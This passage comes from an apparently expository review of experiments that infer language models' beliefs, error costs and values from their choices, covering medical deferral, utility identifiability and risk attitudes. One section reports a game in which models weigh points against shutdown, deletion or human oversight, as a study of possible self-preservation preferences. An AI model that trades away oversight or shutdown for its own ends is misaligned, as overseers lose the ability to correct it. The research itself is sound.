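| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |

The models described their own trade-offs poorly, and often exaggerated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive. Asking how bad each error would be for a specific patient didn't reliably help. It raised the match for Llama 4 Scout to 60.4% but lowered it for DeepSeek R1 to 32.4%.

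A model's choices can be highly consistent with the fitted costs without reflecting a careful trade-off. In some settings the models almost always deferred. A cost of deferral near zero explains that behaviour very well, but so would a simple habit of deferring, in which case we could learn little from the data about how the model compares the two errors.

When the prompt specified costs, the fitted ratios usually moved towards the target. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high effort and in 25% with minimal effort. DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way, and Llama 4 Scout the most likely to overshoot. GPT-5 with high effort came close to the target most often, with "close" defined by Yamin and colleagues as covering 80% to 120% of the distance to it. These models are older than GPT-5.6 Terra and had the extra option of deferring, so it isn't surprising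 that they followed the payoffs less closely than it did.

Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of a model's errors. When they assumed that a cost prompt left beliefs unchanged and that the model fully adopted the new costs, their predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions. When they instead used the costs fitted after the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91. They conclude that the cost prompts worked mainly by changing the implied costs, though models adopted the requested costs only imperfectly. The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they fitted those costs to the same decisions that produced the reductions.

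Supplying a probability appeared to change more than the models' beliefs. If only beliefs had changed, the researchers could have predicted the benefit by inserting the new probability and keeping the old penalties for deferral and wrong diagnoses. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits, compared with 0.75 when the implied penalties were also allowed to change. Given an explicit probability, the models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferral had risen relative to the penalty for a wrong diagnosis.

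The change in implied costs may come partly from how the experiment measured deferral. The prompt asked the model whether it could make a decision, and "No" counted as deferring. A doctor who receives a numerical risk estimate might feel more able to decide without thinking that deferring is any worse. Even supplying the model's own earlier estimate had an effect, although it should have added no new information. The prompt presented it as an existing estimate without naming its source, so the model may have treated it as a second opinion.

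Changing the stakes can also change the belief that the researcher wants to hold fixed. Yamin and colleagues asked models for their probabilities again in prompts that stated the error costs. For GPT-5 with high effort, the new probabilities typically differed from the originals by 11 percentage points, slightly more than the 9-point difference between repeats of the standard prompt. For Llama 4 Scout, they differed by 22 points, compared with 10 between repeats. The fitted costs were similar with either set of probabilities for most models, but changed considerably for Llama. Researchers should therefore ask for the probability again whenever they change the stakes.

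### Can choices separate beliefs, utilities and noise?

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examined what a researcher can recover when neither the beliefs nor the utilities are known in advance. The choice rule is the logit, written with a sensitivity parameter α in place of the noise parameter β:

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = α · [EU(X) − EU(Y)]

Helzner gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. This removes the usual ambiguity about units, so a larger α means that choices follow expected utility (EU) more closely on that scale.

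A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. If the expected utilities are known and at least two options on a menu differ, α is identifiable, because each value of α implies different odds of choosing one over the other. Beliefs and utilities are harder to recover, because they affect choices only through their product. For example, if the alternative is the worst outcome, worth 0, a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5 has the same expected utility as a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6. In simulations with 25 or 50 choices, Helzner recovered α fairly well, but the estimates of beliefs and utilities were imprecise because an error in one could compensate for an error in the other.

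Lotteries with stated odds can break this connection. If the chooser accepts the odds, its own beliefs no longer affect the expected utility. Helzner proves that such choices identify both α and the utilities, provided the lotteries are varied enough, which requires at least as many lotteries as outcomes. Once the utilities are known, the researcher can return to the choices without stated odds and try to infer the beliefs.

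A proof that data can settle a question doesn't show how much data is needed, and in practice the gain from including stated-odds choices was tiny. In 100 simulated experiments, Helzner compared 50 uncertain choices with a mixture of 25 uncertain and 25 stated-odds choices. The mixture narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by only 0.8%, and the estimates were no more accurate. By contrast, doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%.

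This result applies to lotteries that Helzner hadn't chosen for the purpose. For future work, Helzner suggests a more targeted design that would offer a choice between a middling outcome for certain and an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. If the middling outcome is worth 0.6, its utility is 0.1 higher than the gamble's expected utility. With α at 10, the chooser would take the certain outcome 73% of the time. If we already knew α, 100 answers would be enough to estimate the utility to within about 0.04. Collecting 100 answers to one question is easy with a language model, so Helzner's simulations are no reason to give up on stated odds.

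Helzner also applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and gambles on urns with partly unknown contents. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The analysis found a structured effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task, and was inconclusive in the other two. It couldn't recover the models' beliefs, because the fitted formula had 64 or 96 free parameters for beliefs, while the 30 items in each task allowed at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility. More answers about the same items would not fix this. Smolin and Wilder avoided the problem by specifying the payoffs and estimating a single belief for each case.

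Combining stated-odds choices with uncertain ones also requires an assumption about noise, and Helzner's model uses the same α for both. The results from Yamin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that assumption, because GPT-5 with high effort matched its fitted costs in 75% of decisions without a stated probability and in nearly all decisions with one. If stating the odds also makes a model's choices less noisy, researchers should estimate α separately for each kind of choice.

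### Assigned stakes and a model's own values

The main limit of experiments with assigned stakes is that they only test whether a model follows the payoffs in the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test, and the model starts recommending the test when it judges the risk to be one third. This shows that the model understood the instruction and applied it to its belief about the risk, but not that it cares about missed cases.

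Decisions without specified costs reveal more about the model's own trade-offs. If a model starts recommending screening at a risk of 10%, it acts as though a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test. Smolin and Wilder's plain decisions allow this calculation, and the fitted costs in the second column of the table above come from similar decisions. But the model makes these decisions when someone asks for a medical judgement, so they may reflect its idea of good practice more than any preference of its own.

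Contracts provide an intermediate case. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of succeeding at tasks and decided whether to accept contracts. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. The analysis assumed only that utility rises with profit, so it did not establish how much each extra dollar mattered, and the researchers still chose the payoffs.

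To measure a model's own values, a researcher can reverse Smolin and Wilder's design by stating the probabilities and leaving the model to decide how good or bad the outcomes are. For example, option Y changes nothing, while option X has a 55% chance of vaccinating G more children and a 45% chance of destroying L hectares of forest. If a vaccination is worth v to the model and losing a hectare is as bad as w, the effects of one more child and one more hectare have the ratio

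[p/(1 − p)] · (v/w)

When p is 0.55, the odds are 1.22. If adding a child affects the log odds of choosing X 6.1 times as much as adding a hectare, then v/w is 6.1 divided by 1.22, or 5, and the model treats one vaccination as worth five hectares. The noise cancels in this ratio, as it does in Ben's case. Raising p to 0.75 makes the odds 3, so the ratio of the effects should rise to 15. If it stays at 6.1, the model is not using the stated odds, and the estimate of its values is unreliable.

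The calculation assumes that each additional child matters as much as the last, and likewise each additional hectare, which is reasonable for small changes but not for large ones. The researcher can avoid this assumption by keeping both amounts fixed and changing only p. If the model chooses X half the time when p is 20%, the possible gain counts four times as much in its choices as the possible loss, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. This method treats the decision threshold as a measure of value instead of belief.

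### Studies of models' own trade-offs

Several studies have carried out parts of this design. Mazeika and colleagues tested models on lotteries with stated odds and outcomes that the models had valued themselves, but they did so to check the utility scale. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), 21 language models assigned tasks to workers, trading off how accurately the workers would do the tasks against how much they would enjoy them. The prompts varied the project's stakes but gave no instructions on how to weigh the two.

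The researchers divided the weight each model gave to accuracy by the weight it gave to enjoyment, which removes the overall noise. The resulting rate rose with the stakes for every model. The median difference between low-stakes and high-stakes rates was 18.1 for the language models, compared with 3.2 for people. Three of the models always chose by accuracy when the stakes were high, so their high-stakes rates had no upper limit. These choices may reflect the models' own priorities or their view of what a manager would want.

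Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used outcomes that affect the model itself. They adapted a game that Keeling and colleagues used in 2024 to study stipulated pain and pleasure. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty for the model: less computing power, restrictions on its capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 brings free time. The researchers varied the stated intensity of each outcome from 0 to 10, and each of eight models played 50 times at every level.

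The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers that maximised points. The switch point is the intensity at which this share crosses one half. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, and 15 had a switch point within the range tested. The researchers judged that only 5 showed a coherent trade-off, while 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

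These results don't show that the other models were indifferent to deletion. Their prompt set the goal of maximising points, so a model that always picked 3 may simply have followed the instruction. It is also unclear what "deletion" at level 4 out of 10 would mean. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) keeps the same goal in its prompts, and rates pain from 1 to 10 or describes it in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A definite amount, such as an hour without computing power, would be less ambiguous, and removing the instruction to maximise points would make the choice more clearly the model's own.

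In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) also told models the odds. In the basic task, a model chose between an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. It made this choice 50 times at each guaranteed amount. Other versions replaced the tokens with money, processor cores or adjustments to the model's internal activity that would make it more helpful. The reward could go to a human user, another language model or the model itself.

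Across OpenAI's full-size models, the indifference point, meaning the sure amount that was as good as the gamble, rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was essentially risk-neutral, since its figure is what we would expect from a model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens and refuses it for 10. Many of the newest models treated each gamble as a calculation, and what the payoff was had little effect on their choices. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was more cautious and more sensitive to the setting, but its indifference point also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the offers appeared together or separately.

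Buchanan and Foster, by contrast, found that all twelve of their models were averse to risk when choosing between portfolios. Their prompts gave each portfolio's average return and standard deviation, so the models had to decide how much risk mattered before they had a single expected value to maximise. The models also had to answer immediately, in one token. Models that are risk-neutral in simple gambles may therefore be recognising a familiar calculation, and their choices there may be weaker evidence of how they choose when that calculation doesn't determine the answer.

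As Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, their method doesn't separate a dislike of risk from a declining value of each extra unit. A gamble that pays out in only one good also can't show how much the model wants that good. A model is indifferent to a sure amount s when

u(s) = 0.5 · u(20) + 0.5 · u(0)

Multiplying every utility by 100 leaves s unchanged, so a model with a strong preference for processor cores could give the same answers as a model with a weak one. Comparing the strength of two preferences requires a gamble that risks one good for the sake of another, as in the example of vaccinations and forest.

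Even a gamble of that kind measures only how a model weighs the outcomes on average. Suppose a model accepts every stated fact but gives a probability of 0.55 to the view that a vaccination is worth eight hectares, and 0.45 to the view that it is worth two. If the two views share a common unit and the model maximises expected utility, it will respond to changes in the amounts exactly as if it were certain that a vaccination is worth 5.3 hectares. Changing the stakes therefore won't reveal whether the model is still unsure about its values, even when stating the facts has removed factual uncertainty from the choice.
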